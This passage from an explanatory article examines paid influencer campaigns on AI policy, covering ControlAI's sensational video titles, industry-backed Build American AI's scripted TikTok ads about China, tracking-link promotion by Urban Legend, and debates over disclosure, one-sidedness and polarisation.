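The new title had a basis in the paper, but it could still mislead, because someone who reads only the title may think that an AI has killed a person. Many more people read a title than watch the video. If one in 20 people who saw this title clicked on it, it appeared on screens about 200 million times, and about 190 million of those times the person didn't click through to the explanation.

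The larger problem comes from creators repeatedly choosing whichever title gets the most clicks. Even if each title is defensible, together they will leave people with a picture of AI research made up of its most frightening details. Campaigners also risk their credibility, because a viewer who feels tricked by one video has a reason to distrust the next.

ControlAI's partners use similar methods. One of their videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The trick may be to send a message, and the British figures suggest that winning one lawmaker's signature takes at least 1,000 messages.

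### The campaign to beat China

The AI industry's allies also pay creators. The backers of Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups, include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The network's offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy. The industry wants federal rules for AI instead of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

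In spring 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message. Lorenz learned of the campaign when one of the agencies invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed the details. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the campaign, reprints parts of her article.

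The agency wanted creators to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In a sample script, the speaker warned that China could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs. The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and later sought political commentators and men.

The script gives viewers a danger other than superintelligence to worry about, one that makes slowing down seem risky, but it doesn't argue that superintelligence is safe. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether this works. Most voters in the 2025 Fox News poll preferred careful development to racing China, so the campaign has many people to persuade.

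The two mothers named in the WIRED excerpts labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't say who the advertisements were for, so the Tech Oversight Project's phrase "undisclosed influencer ads" isn't quite accurate. If Carol followed one of them, she could tell that someone had paid for the post, but not that the money came from a group with ties to AI companies, which she would need to know to judge it.

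Other posts seem to have had no label. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identifies over 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. The influencers shared a system of tracking links that Model Republic traced to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that declined to comment. This is strong evidence of a coordinated campaign but doesn't prove who paid for each post. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so hidden promotion may not be limited to one side.

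These were mostly text posts with links, not videos. But the tracking method would suit ControlAI, since such links record which creator each click came from. If ControlAI used a separate link for each of its 14 videos, it could publish how many viewers of each one went on to write to a lawmaker.

### Is it fair to pay for this?

Some critics call the campaigns against superintelligence alarmist. The Inquirer says that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That is compatible with AI researchers' 2023 median estimate of the danger, which was 5%, because a 5% danger can be serious without being imminent. A video that presents extinction as nearly certain therefore goes beyond what most researchers believe, though Yudkowsky and Soares do believe it.

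Miotti and colleagues reply that the real failure is that worried experts have kept quiet. They say no one has ever explained the risk of extinction to most of the lawmakers they meet, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win support. Their advice is "Just tell the truth!" This answers the charge that ordinary people can't handle the subject, but it doesn't justify a misleading title.

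OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" for inflammatory rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One attack can't show that warnings about AI make violence more likely, and OpenAI would benefit from quieter critics. Still, a message that reaches tens of millions of people will reach a few who are dangerous, so campaigners have good reason to reject violence explicitly.

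Another complaint is that paid videos give only one side. Hank Green, whose channel took ControlAI's money, says he wants viewers to hear a variety of views, and points to unsponsored interviews with a co-author of the book and with critics of AI hype. He leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI accepted a presenter who disagrees with it, so it can hardly be accused of buying his opinion. But most creators don't have Green's audience or income, and may find it harder to contradict a sponsor.

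Sponsors can also influence creators without giving them a script. An organiser of the Berkeley bootcamp said he would encourage videos that argued against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the bootcamp's videos and saw none that did. The organisers had chosen the participants, housed them and introduced them to Yudkowsky, so it would be surprising if many had left as sceptics. The organiser admitted that people have an incentive to agree with whoever runs a programme.

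The investor Marc Andreessen said that "unaccountable dark money" fuelled the movement. When the reporter asked participants whether they were manufacturing a movement that only looked spontaneous, most shrugged. One agreed that, by the technical definition, they were. Another said that artists have always needed money and that audiences still decide whom they like. That is true of musicians, but political videos are meant to win support for a law, so their viewers have a stronger claim to know who funds them, whether the money comes from MIRI or from the co-founder of OpenAI.

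Finally, spending by the opposing camps may be polarising the debate. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, says it has led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, and that AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Campaigners answer that their cause unites people who agree on little else. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute names Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders among its allies, and ControlAI's British supporters come from several parties.

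An alliance of famous people doesn't show that their followers agree, though. Since 2023, liberals have become much more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity. Nobody has shown that paid videos caused any of that gap. But Build American AI chose its first influencers for their left-leaning audiences, and Urban Legend's influencers are mostly on the right. Liberals and conservatives may therefore increasingly hear about AI from different paid influencers.
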